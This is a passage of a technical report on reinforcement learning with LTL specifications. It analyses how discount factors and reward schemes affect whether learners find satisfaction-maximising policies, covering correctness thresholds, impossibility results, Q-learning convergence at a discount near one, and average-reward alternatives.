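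A designer who does not know δ can also use the bound of Voloshin and colleagues. With m = 20 and γ_B = 0.999, the agent loses at most 4 percentage points of satisfaction probability, whatever the gap is. By the same reasoning as before, a designer who will accept a loss of ε needs only 1 − γ_B ≤ ε/f and can ignore gaps smaller than ε. The last row of the table shows why this is often the better way to choose γ_B. The threshold there is 0.9995, but an agent with a lower γ_B would give up only one percentage point.

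### How the threshold can grow exponentially

In the example above, 20 accepting visits required about 20 states. But a small environment can produce a huge number of transient visits. Suppose each step of a doomed route depends on a fair coin toss. Each tail brings an accepting visit and resets a count of heads, and 20 heads in a row lead to a trap. The route needs only 22 states, and every random transition has probability 1/2.

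Let q = 2⁻²⁰ be the probability that the next 20 tosses are all heads. After each tail the route starts afresh, so the number N of accepting visits is k with probability (1 − q)ᵏq. This gives

E[γ_Bᴺ] = q/(1 − (1 − q)γ_B)

and the route's value is one minus this. If the other route succeeds with probability 0.5, the agent chooses correctly only if the doomed route's value is below 0.5, which requires

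1 − γ_B < q/(1 − q) = 1/(2²⁰ − 1)

γ_B must be within about one millionth of 1. Each extra head in the required sequence adds one state and roughly halves the permitted distance from 1.

| Heads in a row before the trap | Average number of accepting visits | Threshold for γ_B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 0.968 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.99902 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.99999905 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 0.9999999991 |

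At γ_B = 0.99999, the route with 20 heads has a value of about 0.91, so an agent would prefer it to a route that succeeds nine times in ten. The threshold depends on how long a failing policy can run before it fails, so it cannot be determined from the number of states or from how unlikely the individual transitions are. The time before failure can grow exponentially with the size of the product.

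### When there is no threshold

With infinitely many policies, m may be infinite, and then the bound of Voloshin and colleagues gives no guarantee. Suppose a car must keep driving laps, and its controller has a setting v, with 0 < v ≤ 1, equal to the probability of crashing on each lap. Every setting eventually leads to a crash, but the average number of laps is about 1/v, which has no upper limit. If the agent could instead take a route that succeeds with probability 0.9, that would be the right choice. But for any fixed γ_B below one, a small enough v gives the car a value above 0.9. At γ_B = 0.999, any v below about 0.0001 is enough.

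The same thing can happen in a finite product if the policy can choose actions at random. A policy that takes a fatal exit with probability v on every lap is like the car. Voloshin and colleagues avoid this case by noting that some deterministic policy always maximises the return, so they need to compare only finitely many policies.

They also argue that because computers have finite precision, the number of policies is finite in practice, and so is m. That is correct, so a threshold exists, but it is too close to one for any learner to use. If the controller stores v as an ordinary 32-bit number, the smallest positive values are around 10⁻³⁸, and m is around 10³⁸.

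### The second discount factor

A learner that also applies γ at non-accepting states needs a second condition, because the discount between visits lowers the value of successful policies. Let n be an upper bound on the mean number of non-accepting steps between returns to an accepting state, under a best policy once it has settled. The lower bound that Bozkurt and colleagues derive implies that the gaps reduce the value by at most n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B). Leaving aside the one-off delay before the run settles, the agent therefore chooses correctly if

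(1 − γ_B)f + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) < δ

The two terms pull γ_B in opposite directions. The condition leaves most room for γ when each term takes up half of δ, which gives

γ_B = 1 − δ/(2f) and 1 − γ < δ²/(4fn)

An initial delay of t steps adds at most t(1 − γ) to the left side of the first condition, which is usually much less than the effect of the gaps.

| δ | f | n | γ_B | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
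| 0.5 | 20 | 100 | 0.9875 | 0.99997 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 100 | 0.9975 | 0.9999988 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.99975 | 0.9999994 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.9875 | 0.9999997 |

If the gap between two policies is five times smaller, γ_B must be five times closer to one and γ must be twenty-five times closer.

These values are sufficient but not always necessary. In the first row, suppose the failing route makes 20 accepting visits and the other route has a 0.5 probability of entering a loop with 100 non-accepting steps between accepting visits. At γ_B = 0.9875, the agent already chooses correctly when γ is above 0.99984. The rule γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ) is close to the best choice here. It satisfies the condition when 1 − γ_B is below δ/(f + n), or about 0.0042, which requires γ to be above about 0.99998.

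By the same condition, the discount factors 0.99 and 0.99999 that Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments are safe whenever 0.01f + 0.001n is less than δ. With ten transient visits (f = 10) and gaps of 100 steps (n = 100), the sum is 0.2, so the factors are safe for any satisfaction gap δ above 0.2. With 100 transient visits, the sum exceeds 1, so no satisfaction gap is large enough.

### A published rule for choosing both parameters

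*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, by Shao and Kwiatkowska, gives explicit formulas for the two parameters. In their scheme, the reward at an accepting state can be any number up to a limit U, and the discount there is one minus the reward. If every accepting state earns exactly U, this is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U. The formulas use three averages:

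- C is the number of accepting visits before a failing run enters a rejecting recurrent class.
- L is the number of non-accepting states before a successful run enters an accepting recurrent class.
- N is the number of steps between accepting visits in that class.

Their theorem states only that suitable values of U and γ exist for a finite environment. In the accompanying discussion, they recommend

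U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C × N + L)

The main text says these values are sufficient to ensure optimality, and the appendix adds the assumption that δ is about 0.5. Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, repeats the formulas and the assumption about δ, and states explicitly that the environment must be finite.

However, the formulas do not guarantee the right policy. In the earlier comparison, C is 20, so U is 0.05. The failing route then has a value of 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 0.64. A route that succeeds with probability 0.5 cannot have a value above 0.5, so the agent chooses the route that is certain to fail, even though δ is exactly 0.5.

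The rule can also fail when the gap is larger. Suppose the second route succeeds with certainty and makes an accepting visit every 100 steps, starting almost at once. The formula then gives a γ of about 0.9995, at which this route has a value of about 0.52. The agent still chooses the other route, which is certain to fail.

To prove that the agent chooses correctly, the lower bound on the best policy's return would have to exceed the upper bound on the return of every worse policy. But with U = 1/C, the proof's upper bound on a failing run's return is 1 − (1 − 1/C)ᶜ, or about 0.63 for large C. Its lower bound on a successful run's return, with the recommended γ, is only about 0.37.

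Shao and Kwiatkowska illustrate the formulas with a grid in which one row gives ten accepting visits and then ends in a rejecting cell. The other route leads to a permanently accepting cell about ten steps from the start, but it passes through a random gate that sends the agent the right way with probability 0.8. They recommend U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. If every accepting visit earns 0.1, the first row has a return of about 0.62 and the gate route 0.48, so the recommended values favor the wrong route.

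Their experiments avoid this error by using γ = 0.99, at which even constant rewards favour the gate route (0.72 to 0.64). They also make the reward grow with the number of accepting visits so far, which gives less credit to a run that fails after only ten visits. Growing rewards would favour the gate route even at γ = 0.95, but they help only if failing runs end before the rewards reach their limit.

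Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest upper bounds for designers who do not know the three averages. If |S| is the number of states and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability, they bound C and L by |S|/p_min, and N by |S|. None of these bounds holds in general. In the coin-tossing route, |S|/p_min is 44, but the average number of accepting visits before the trap is over a million. If the trap were an accepting loop and the tails brought no accepting visits, L would exceed 44 by even more. The bound on N fails for a loop with one accepting state and one waiting state that the run leaves with probability 0.001 at each step. This loop has only two states, but about 1,000 steps pass between visits to the accepting state.

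### Bounds on the Blackwell discount factor

For problems with ordinary rewards, *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) bounds a related quantity, the discount factor above which every return-maximising policy is Blackwell-optimal, and so stays optimal as γ approaches one. The paper gives an upper bound for any finite MDP, which depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the transition probabilities. The gap between this bound and one shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows.

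A coin-tossing example shows that values this close to one can be necessary. Suppose an early route enters an accepting loop after one step with probability 0.9, and a late route enters one with probability 1, but only after a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row. Both loops accept at every step. The late route takes about 2.1 million tosses on average, so under ordinary discounting it has the higher return only if 1 − γ is below about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

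When an LTL task gives a constant reward for every accepting visit, choosing a discount factor above a bound on the Blackwell discount factor does not guarantee a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification. The Blackwell-optimal policy itself may not maximize that probability, as in the choice between loops A and B.

The bounds are more useful once the designer has fixed γ_B. The total reward is then finite even without γ, and a γ above the Blackwell discount factor of the resulting reward problem does not make a worse policy optimal. The designer can therefore use a bound on that factor to choose γ for the given γ_B, but not to check whether γ_B itself is high enough, because that depends on the satisfaction gap and the transient visits.

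### Why a learner cannot discover the threshold

The thresholds so far depend on f, n and δ, which in turn depend on the transition probabilities. Without prior knowledge, no amount of data fixed in advance is enough to estimate these quantities during learning and set the discount accordingly.

Consider a robot that can choose between a route with a known success probability of 0.5 and a loop that makes an accepting visit at every step. At each step in the loop, the robot slides into a danger zone with an unknown probability q. If q is zero, the loop always succeeds. If q is positive, however small, the loop always fails in the end. In that case, its value without a discount between visits is

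(1 − γ_B)/(1 − (1 − q)γ_B)

and the robot correctly avoids the loop only if 1 − γ_B is below q/(1 + q). As q gets smaller, the threshold for γ_B moves ever closer to one. Yet when q is exactly zero, the loop is the right choice and every γ_B leads to it. The threshold is therefore most demanding in environments that look almost the same as one in which it disappears.

The difficulty extends beyond discounting. Suppose a learning algorithm is at least 90% likely, after a million steps, to return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within 0.1 of the best possible.

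1. If q = 0, the algorithm must choose the loop in at least 90% of cases, because the other route is only half as likely to succeed.
2. If q = 10⁻⁸, a million steps in the loop will pass without a slide 99% of the time. The algorithm then has exactly the same data as before.
3. It therefore still chooses the loop in at least 89% of cases. But the loop now has satisfaction probability 0, while the other route has 0.5.

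The guarantee fails in at least one of the two environments. Allowing more steps does not help, because there is always a smaller q for which the guarantee still fails.

A guarantee of this type, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), requires one limit on the amount of data needed in any environment of a given size. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that PAC learning is possible only for formulas that are always settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "reach b within ten steps". *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alur and colleagues, gives a similar impossibility result for safety tasks, in which something bad must never happen. These results apply to every learning algorithm, including those that estimate the transition probabilities directly, so choosing a better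 reward or discount cannot avoid them.

Voloshin and colleagues accept the result but argue that good heuristics are still worth having. They compare the situation to SAT solvers, which solve many practical instances of a logic problem that has no known fast general method. They also point out that when eventual discounting leads to a bad policy, that policy is hard to tell apart from a successful one. That is true of a loop with q = 10⁻⁸, which runs for a hundred million steps on average. It is less reassuring when γ_B is low, because at γ_B = 0.99 a loop that lasts 200 steps on average already has a value of about 0.67.

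The impossibility results do not rule out learning in the limit. For example, the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues for reaching a target state eventually produces only optimal policies, but its user cannot tell when this has happened. Similarly, a designer who keeps raising γ_B in a finite product will eventually pass the correctness threshold, but a policy that has stopped changing is no evidence of having passed it. In the robot's choice, the loop stays optimal until 1 − γ_B falls below about q.

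### Which prior knowledge is enough

The robot's problem becomes manageable if the designer knows a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition, say 0.001. If the robot could slide out of the loop, it would then be at least 99% likely to do so within 4,603 steps. After that many steps without a slide, the learner can treat the loop as safe with 99% confidence. The designer can also choose the discount, because any γ_B above about 0.999 would make the robot avoid an unsafe loop.

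For larger environments, the designer also needs the number of product states, k. Under a deterministic memoryless policy, some path of at most k steps leads from any transient state to a recurrent class, and the run follows it with probability at least p_minᵏ. The run therefore settles within k/p_minᵏ steps on average, so f cannot be larger than this. A designer who will accept a loss of ε can choose

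1 − γ_B ≤ ε × p_minᵏ/k

With k = 20, p_min = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, this bound puts γ_B within about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of one. Unlike |S|/p_min, it accounts for long sequences of coin tosses. The earlier example shows that the exponential dependence on k is sometimes unavoidable.

A minimum transition probability limits the loss but does not reveal the correctness threshold, because δ can still be arbitrarily small. Two actions that succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.501, for instance, need no transition less likely than 0.499. To bound δ, the designer needs to know something like the precision of the probabilities. If they are all multiples of 1/D, the equations for the satisfaction probabilities have solutions with denominators of at most Dᵏ. Two different satisfaction probabilities then differ by at least 1/D²ᵏ, and γ_B is certain to be above the threshold if

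1 − γ_B < 1/(k × D³ᵏ)

The resulting values are far too cautious for practical use. For example, the charging robot without oil has six reachable product states, and its transition probabilities are multiples of 1/20. The formula requires 1 − γ_B to be below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, but every γ_B between 0 and 1 works because the robot's failing runs make no accepting visits.

The designer might also know the graph of the environment, meaning which transitions are possible. They could then find the regions of the product where success can be certain and reward the agent only for reaching one. Transient accepting visits would earn no reward, and γ_B would no longer be needed. But the graph alone does not limit how long learning takes. Suppose the robot waits in a state from which it reaches its goal with probability q₁ at each step and a trap with probability q₂. It succeeds with probability q₁/(q₁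 + q₂), and if q₁ and q₂ are both around 10⁻⁸, a million steps will usually provide no information about their ratio.

In continuous environments, knowledge of the physical dynamics can replace a minimum probability. Voloshin and colleagues mention tasks that require a system to reach a region and stay there. If the control input enters the equations of motion linearly, a designer may be able to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every path of the controlled system until the system settles. Finding one proves that the policy satisfies the formula, which cannot be proved from any finite set of observed runs.

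They also suggest relaxing the task so that the system has to behave correctly only for a long but finite time. With a fixed time limit, a finite number of steps always determines whether the formula is satisfied, so the formula falls within the class that Yang, Littman and Carbin show to be learnable. The leaky loop is also no longer a difficult case. If the robot has to stay safe for a million steps, a loop with q = 10⁻⁸ succeeds 99% of the time, and the learner is right to choose it.

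## Learning with a discount factor at or near one

Setting γ_B and γ high enough for the right policy to have the highest value also makes that policy harder to learn, because standard algorithms rely on discounting to remove errors from their estimates. At γ = 1, an algorithm can reach false values and never correct them, while just below one it would correct them eventually, but perhaps not within any practical training time. Calculations below without a named source are original to this report.

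### The Bellman equation and contraction

Most of these algorithms keep an estimate of each state's value and adjust it to agree with the estimates for the states that follow. They aim to satisfy the Bellman equation, under which a state's value equals its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. For a fixed policy in the two-factor scheme, the equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B × (average V of the next state) at an accepting state

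V(s) = γ × (average V of the next state) at any other state

If the transition probabilities are known, the algorithm can start from any estimates and repeatedly replace each one with the right-hand side. If no estimate is wrong by more than e, the average over next states is also wrong by at most e, and multiplying by γ reduces the error to at most γe. Q-learning depends on this shrinking, called a contraction. After k rounds the error is at most γᵏe, so for γ below one the equation has a single solution and the algorithm approaches it from any starting point.

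Setting γ = 1 removes the contraction at every non-accepting state. Errors there shrink only if the run later reaches an accepting state, where γ_B still applies.

### A loop that can have any value

Xuan and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example of three states. From the start, action α leads to an accepting state that loops to itself, and action β leads to a non-accepting state that does the same. Action α always succeeds and β always fails. At γ = 1 the equations for the two loops are

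V(accepting) = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B V(accepting)

V(non-accepting) = V(non-accepting)

The accepting loop must have a value of 1, but any number satisfies the equation for the other loop. Its true value is 0, because it never earns a reward. If an algorithm starts with an estimate of 2 there, no number of visits will change it, and the agent will choose β. At γ = 0.99 the equation would be V = 0.99V, which only 0 satisfies.

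For a fixed policy, rejecting recurrent classes, meaning those with no accepting state, are the only source of this ambiguity. Xuan and colleagues prove that the true values are the only solution at γ = 1 if every state in every rejecting class has the value 0. The proof deals with three groups of states:

1. In an accepting recurrent class, one can skip the non-accepting states and look only at the moves from one accepting state to the next. Every such move carries the discount γ_B, so contraction applies and all values in the class must be 1.
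2. In a rejecting class, the condition sets the values to 0.
3. A run leaves the transient states with probability one, so the values of the classes it can enter determine theirs.

*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) gives a stricter rule, which allows γ = 1 when every run reaches, with probability one, an end state that gives no further reward. Ending runs at random at accepting visits does not always meet this rule, because a run in a rejecting class makes no accepting visits and so never ends.

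The designer can prevent some of these errors without knowing the environment. For example, once the charging robot's automaton is in its "failed" state, no later event can lead to acceptance, so the software can set the value there to 0. But a rejecting class can also arise because the robot is stuck somewhere in the environment, and the designer can't detect that from the automaton alone.

### What a start from zero guarantees

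If all estimates start at zero, those in rejecting classes stay at zero, because each update there only averages zeros. Xuan and Wang prove that the estimates then converge to the true values even at γ = 1. A single round of updates may leave the largest error unchanged, but enough rounds always reduce it.

They illustrate this with a chain in which an accepting state A and a non-accepting state B lead to each other, and a third state C leads to B. If γ_B = 0.99 and all values start at zero, every error is initially 1. The discount at A reduces A's error to 0.99 in the first round. The improvement reaches B in the second round and C in the third, so the largest error stays at 1 until the third round, when it falls to 0.99. After that it falls by 1% every two rounds, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 900 rounds.

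In general, let M be the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting classes, and let p_min be the smallest non-zero transition probability under the policy. After k rounds, the largest error is at most

(1 − (1 − γ_B) × p_minᴹ)^⌊k/(M+1)⌋

times the largest true value, where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The term p_minᴹ appears because, from any of these M states, the run has at least that probability of leaving the group within M steps. It then reaches either an accepting state, where the discount reduces the error, or a rejecting class, where the error is zero.

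The bound guarantees convergence, but not that it will be fast. With 20 such states, a p_min of 1/2 and γ_B = 0.99, it guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error only after about ten billion rounds. Many chains converge much faster, but convergence can be very slow, as in the coin-tossing routes described earlier.

The theorem assumes that the value estimates start at zero, the transition probabilities are known and the policy is fixed. Xuan and Wang left value iteration and Q-learning to future work because both change the policy as they run, and a new policy may have different rejecting classes. With known probabilities, value iteration from zero converges to the true values, because its estimate after k rounds is the highest expected return any policy can earn in k steps, which rises towards the true value and never exceeds it. Q-learning lacks this guarantee because a few lucky samples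 can push an estimate above the true value.

### A larger test, with and without a neural network

The researchers who gave the three-state example later tested their condition on a product with 1,040 states, 53 of them accepting. They learned a policy with Q-learning and kept it fixed. Under this policy, the product had two accepting recurrent classes and one rejecting recurrent class of four states. They set γ = 1, ran six million rounds of updates with the known transition probabilities, and compared the results with the exact satisfaction probabilities.

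When the algorithm started from zero, its largest error was 0.446 at γ_B = 0.999, 0.074 at 0.9999 and 0.008 at 0.99999. It had converged in each case, so these errors come from the objective. All three are consistent with failing runs that make about 800 accepting visits on average, with the same chance of failing after each visit.

With other initial estimates, the four rejecting states kept wrong values, which then spread to the states that lead to them. For γ_B = 0.99999, the researchers report largest errors of 16.75 from a random start between 0 and 1, and 3.238 from a positive constant below 1. These figures are probably the square root of the sum of squared errors over all states, since estimates that start between 0 and 1 stay in that range and no single state could have an error above 1. If so, and if the constant was 0.1, the second figure would mean an error of about 0.1 in each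 of some 900 states.

The researchers also trained a neural network to estimate the values at γ_B = 0.999 and γ = 1. A network uses the same parameters for many states, so training it on one state also changes its estimates for others. They compared three setups:

- an ordinary random start;
- a start with all estimates close to zero;
- training without the four rejecting states, with a value of 0 for any move into them.

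In all three setups, the average squared mismatch in the Bellman equation fell below 0.00001, but the values were much more accurate in the third than in the other two. When the estimates started near zero, those for the rejecting states soon drifted to a wrong level and stayed there. A small mismatch was therefore no evidence that the values were correct. An ordinary learner cannot use the third setup, which requires knowing which states are rejecting.

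Setting γ slightly below one gives the equation a single solution, but it may not help a network much in finding it. At γ = 0.99999, a false value of 0.5 in a rejecting loop creates a mismatch of only 0.000005 between the two sides of the equation, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ when squared. Training that stops at an average mismatch of 0.00001 could easily miss the solution.

### Q-learning and the order of limits

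Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken by a fraction, called the learning rate, of the way towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. The estimates converge to the right values if γ is below one, rewards are bounded, the learning rates decrease at a suitable pace, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

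In 2020, Hahn and colleagues gave an example of how learning fails at γ = 1. The agent has two actions. "Wait" returns to the same state without an accepting transition. "Try" makes an accepting transition, which ends the run in the target state with probability 1/2, since γ_B is 1/2. Otherwise the run returns to the same state or enters a dead end, with equal probability. No policy can satisfy the formula, and the true value of the state is 2/3.

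Suppose the learning rate is 1/2 and "try" happens to reach the target five times in a row, which raises its estimate from 0 to 0.97. If the agent then waits five times, the estimate for waiting rises to 0.94. That estimate can never fall, because each update moves it towards the higher of the two estimates, which is never lower than its own. Later failures will lower the estimate for "try", and the agent will then prefer to wait.

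The mistake is harmless in this example because every policy fails. But if the agent also had an action that succeeded with probability 0.9, it might still prefer to wait forever. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition instead of a reward at the target, the estimates almost surely grow without limit.

A γ below one lets the false estimate decline, but slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate takes about 340 updates to fall from 0.94 to 2/3 if γ is 0.99, and about 340,000 if γ is 0.99999. New lucky streaks may raise it again in the meantime.

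This is why Hahn and colleagues require the learning rate to go to zero for each fixed γ below one before γ goes to one. In this order, the estimates become accurate for each γ, and those accurate values approach the undiscounted ones. In the opposite order, γ reaches one while the learning rate is still positive. Lucky streaks then keep raising the estimate for waiting and nothing lowers it, so it climbs towards 1 however small the learning rate is. In practice, a designer who raises γ should also lower the learning rate, which makes training even longer.

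### The cost of a long horizon

If γ is read as the probability of continuing at each step, a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This number, called the effective horizon, roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks. The table shows how two measures of learning effort change with it.

| γ | Effective horizon | Rounds to cut the error bound γᵏ by a factor of 100 | Loss from one wasted step, if the value is 1 |
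|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 458 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 0.001 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 460,515 | 0.00001 |

The third column assumes known transition probabilities. Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 would need roughly ten times as many updates of each state, even without noise. The two-factor scheme can do better than the table suggests where accepting visits are frequent, because each visit also shrinks errors by a factor of γ_B. In rejecting classes, only γ shrinks them.

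A high γ_B also slows learning. At a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate that starts at zero for a state in an accepting loop takes about 1,000 accepting visits to reach 63% of its true value if γ_B is 0.99, and about 100,000 if γ_B is 0.9999.

The last column shows how small the difference between two actions can become. If both lead to success with probability 0.8 but one wastes a step first, their values differ by less than 0.00001 at γ = 0.99999. At a learning rate of 0.1, random successes and failures make each estimate fluctuate by about 0.09, which hides the difference. Telling the actions apart reliably by simple averaging would take about 20 billion samples of each. A single wasted step does no harm, but an agent that cannot distinguish the actions may waste a step every time and never make progress.

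Late rewards also slow learning, because ordinary Q-learning passes information back only one step per visit. On a 100-step route with a reward only at the end, the estimate at the start stays at zero for the first 99 runs. At a learning rate of 0.1, it reaches half its correct value after about 1,000 runs. This happens at any γ, but tasks with long delays are the ones that need a high γ. If the agent earns a reward only at the target state, a high γ_B also makes that reward rare. At γ_B = 0.9999, even an episode with 80 accepting transitions reaches the target less than 1% of the time.

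Training episodes are usually much shorter than the effective horizon, but this does not always prevent learning. When an episode is cut short, Q-learning can still use its estimate for the last state reached to account for what would have happened later. The charging robot on the oily floor, for instance, charges about 40 times in 80 steps and slides in about 4% of episodes, so over 20,000 episodes it would slide hundreds of times, often enough to learn about the danger.

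Short episodes prevent learning if the agent always starts in the same place and the goal is too far away. An agent cannot discover an accepting loop 100 steps from the start in episodes of 80 steps. If the software treats the cut-off as the true end of the run, the agent's value estimates also exclude rewards more than one episode length ahead, whatever γ is.

### When the right policy appears before the right values

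In Hahn and colleagues' "deferred" experiment, Q-learning reliably found the right policy only when γ_B was high enough for its value estimates of the doomed and successful actions to differ.

If the doomed chain has 20 accepting transitions, which is about what the model's 41 states allow, the true values of the two actions differ by γ_B²⁰. This difference is 0.12 at γ_B = 0.9 and one millionth at 0.5. At 0.1 it is 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to distinguish two double-precision numbers close to 1, so the computed values would tie even without sampling error.

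The estimated value of the doomed action kept falling after the policy became correct, and reached 0 only at γ_B = 0.9999. An agent may therefore choose correctly while its values are still poor estimates of the satisfaction probability. Hahn and colleagues also expect the policies found during training to improve steadily when success with probability 1 is possible. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because it involves only one decision and the satisfaction probability jumped from 0.5 to 1.

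The choice of automaton can also affect how misleading transient accepting visits are. In a 2021 paper, Hahn and colleagues compared two automata for the formula FG x ∨ GF y. The environment had 108 decision points in two long chains, and chance determined which chain the agent followed. In one chain, the agent saw x for a long time and then only y; in the other, the order was reversed. One automaton could lead the agent to commit to "x forever" too early. After 2,000 episodes with that automaton, the agent usually had a policy that succeeded half the time, while with the other it reliably learned to succeed with probability one. So a designer may be able to avoid some misleading rewards without raising γ_B.

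### Learning speed under four reward schemes

The 2020 comparison by Hahn and colleagues used γ = 0.99999 throughout. For each problem and reward scheme, they varied the rate of random actions, the learning rate and whether it decayed, the number and length of episodes, and γ_B. They ran each combination three times. The table gives the shortest times, in seconds, among settings whose estimated return was within 5% of the highest and whose policy had a satisfaction probability within 1% of the best.

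| Problem | Product states | Reward at the target | Reward of 1 per visit, random ending | Biased discount | Constant discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small frozen lake | 48 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 0.38 | 8.74 |
| Windy grid with diagonal moves | 256 | 1.02 | 20.69 | 1.30 | 36.77 |
| Grid with a 25-state automaton | 352 | 1.17 | 12.77 | 1.70 | 44.58 |
| Traffic network | 462 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.11 |

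These times do not include the search for good settings. They also depend on a model checker, which a designer could not use in an unknown environment.

With a reward of 1 per visit and a random ending, some estimates reached about 3.5 times the true value. Hahn and colleagues attribute this to a known bias in Q-learning. Each update uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is too high on average. This bias can build up when γ is close to one. In a loop without accepting states, an upward error of 0.00001 per step can add up to about 1 at γ = 0.99999, but only to about 0.001 at γ = 0.99.

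The bias also affected the choice of settings, because picking the settings with the highest estimated return tends to favor those that overestimate it. Hahn and colleagues suggest double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate instead, but do not test it in this comparison. They also report very similar results with lower discount factors, so the experiment does not show how much of the difficulty came from γ itself.

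### Faster learning at a moderate discount

In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, Shao and Kwiatkowska used a much shorter horizon in their experiments, with γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 0.1, which corresponds to γ_B = 0.9. They tested two additions to Q-learning: rewards that grow with each accepting visit, and the reuse of experience across automaton states, as in the method of Voloshin and colleagues.

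They compared these methods with those of Bozkurt et al., Hahn et al. and Hasanbeig et al. on three tasks, with 100 runs each. A model checker measured the satisfaction probability after every 10,000 training steps.

- **Random gate.** The agent chooses between the doomed row and the gate from the earlier grid example. Episodes lasted 100 steps. The two additions together gave the best results, and the method of Hasanbeig and colleagues did not converge to the best policy.
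- **Frozen lake.** The agent has to keep returning to one of two camps on slippery ice without falling into a hole. Episodes lasted 200 steps. The methods that reused experience converged after about 150,000 steps, while the three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million.
- **Office.** The agent chooses between two patrol tasks and must avoid obstacles. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. Both additions together were again fastest, and the method of Hahn and colleagues was slowest.

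In the office, training took 97 seconds to converge with growing rewards alone, 70 with reused experience alone, and 28 with both. Reusing experience made each training step slower, but the added time was small compared with the time saved by needing fewer steps.

The random gate shows why growing rewards might help. With constant rewards, the values of the two routes differ by only 0.08, and at the learning rate of 0.1, the gate's random outcomes alone make its estimated value fluctuate by about that much. Growing rewards lower the value of the doomed row to around 0.4, which makes the right choice much easier to recognise.

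Most of these comparisons do not test the effect of discounting, because the method of Bozkurt and colleagues used the same two discount factors as the new methods. Shao and Kwiatkowska varied the parameters separately on the random gate task. Learning failed to find the best policy when they lowered γ to 0.9 or raised the maximum reward to 0.5. Raising γ to 0.995 or lowering the maximum reward to 0.01 did not harm learning. The designer therefore had some leeway in setting the parameters on this task. However, its longest path has only about 100 steps, and a γ of 0.995 gives a horizon of only 200.

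## Replacing discounted return with average reward

Average reward has no discount factor to set. Neither a delay before the first accepting visit nor a finite number of transient accepting visits changes it. But the frequency error remains, so an agent may still give up certain satisfaction of the specification for a loop with more frequent accepting visits.

For some tasks, a designer can choose rewards that remove the differences in frequency. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* does this for reaching a target and for avoiding a bad state. To reward reaching a target, the agent earns 0 at each step before it arrives and 1 at every step afterwards. Each successful run then averages 1 and each failing run 0, so a policy's average reward equals its satisfaction probability. (The reachability task of Hahn and colleagues can be read in this way too.)

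The same paper proves that this is impossible for GF b if the rewards depend only on the labels. It considers rewards from a reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads what happens at each step, updates its state and outputs a reward. The proof runs as follows:

1. Seeing b at every step must earn a higher average reward than never seeing it. Since the machine has finitely many cycles, the difference is at least some fixed ε.
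2. Now suppose that b occurs only once in a very long stretch of steps. The average reward is then almost the same as if b never occurred.
3. Compare this with a gamble that leads to b at every step with probability just below 1, and otherwise to a dead end. The gamble has the higher average reward, but only the route with rare visits to b is certain to satisfy the formula.

Kazemi and colleagues avoid this result by restricting the tasks and environments so that a faster loop never lowers the satisfaction probability, while Le and colleagues avoid it by letting the rewards depend on more than the labels.

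### Tasks that early mistakes cannot spoil

*Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) gave a method for absolute liveness specifications. Kazemi and colleagues published an extended version in March 2026. A specification has absolute liveness if some run satisfies it and adding any finite beginning to a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. For an LTL formula φ, this means φ is satisfiable and equivalent to F φ. The formulas F a, GF a and FG a all qualify.

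No finite prefix can violate such a specification, but absolute liveness requires more. For example, the formula a ∨ F b is true if a holds at the first step or b happens at some time. No prefix can violate it, because b can still happen later. But the formula is not absolutely live, because a run that starts with a and never reaches b satisfies it, yet stops satisfying it if we add a step with neither label at the start.

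The charging task GF c ∧ G ¬d does not qualify, because a single early visit to the danger zone violates it. A designer could instead apply the method to F(GF c ∧ G ¬d), which requires the robot to charge infinitely often and to enter the danger zone only finitely often. However, this formula allows any finite number of visits to the danger zone, which may not be acceptable.

Kazemi and colleagues also assume that the environment is communicating, meaning some policy can reach any state from any other. Under both assumptions, the maximum satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. If some policy has a positive chance of success, the agent can try it, return to the start if the attempt fails, and try again. With probability 1, an attempt eventually succeeds, and the earlier failures do not prevent the run from satisfying the specification.

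This rules out the earlier choice between the slow, certain loop A and the fast, risky loop B, because B's failures end in a sink with no exit. If the sink led back to the start, the agent could retry B after each failure and would enter the fast loop with probability one. Both loops would then satisfy the formula with probability one, and average reward would be higher for B only because it is faster.

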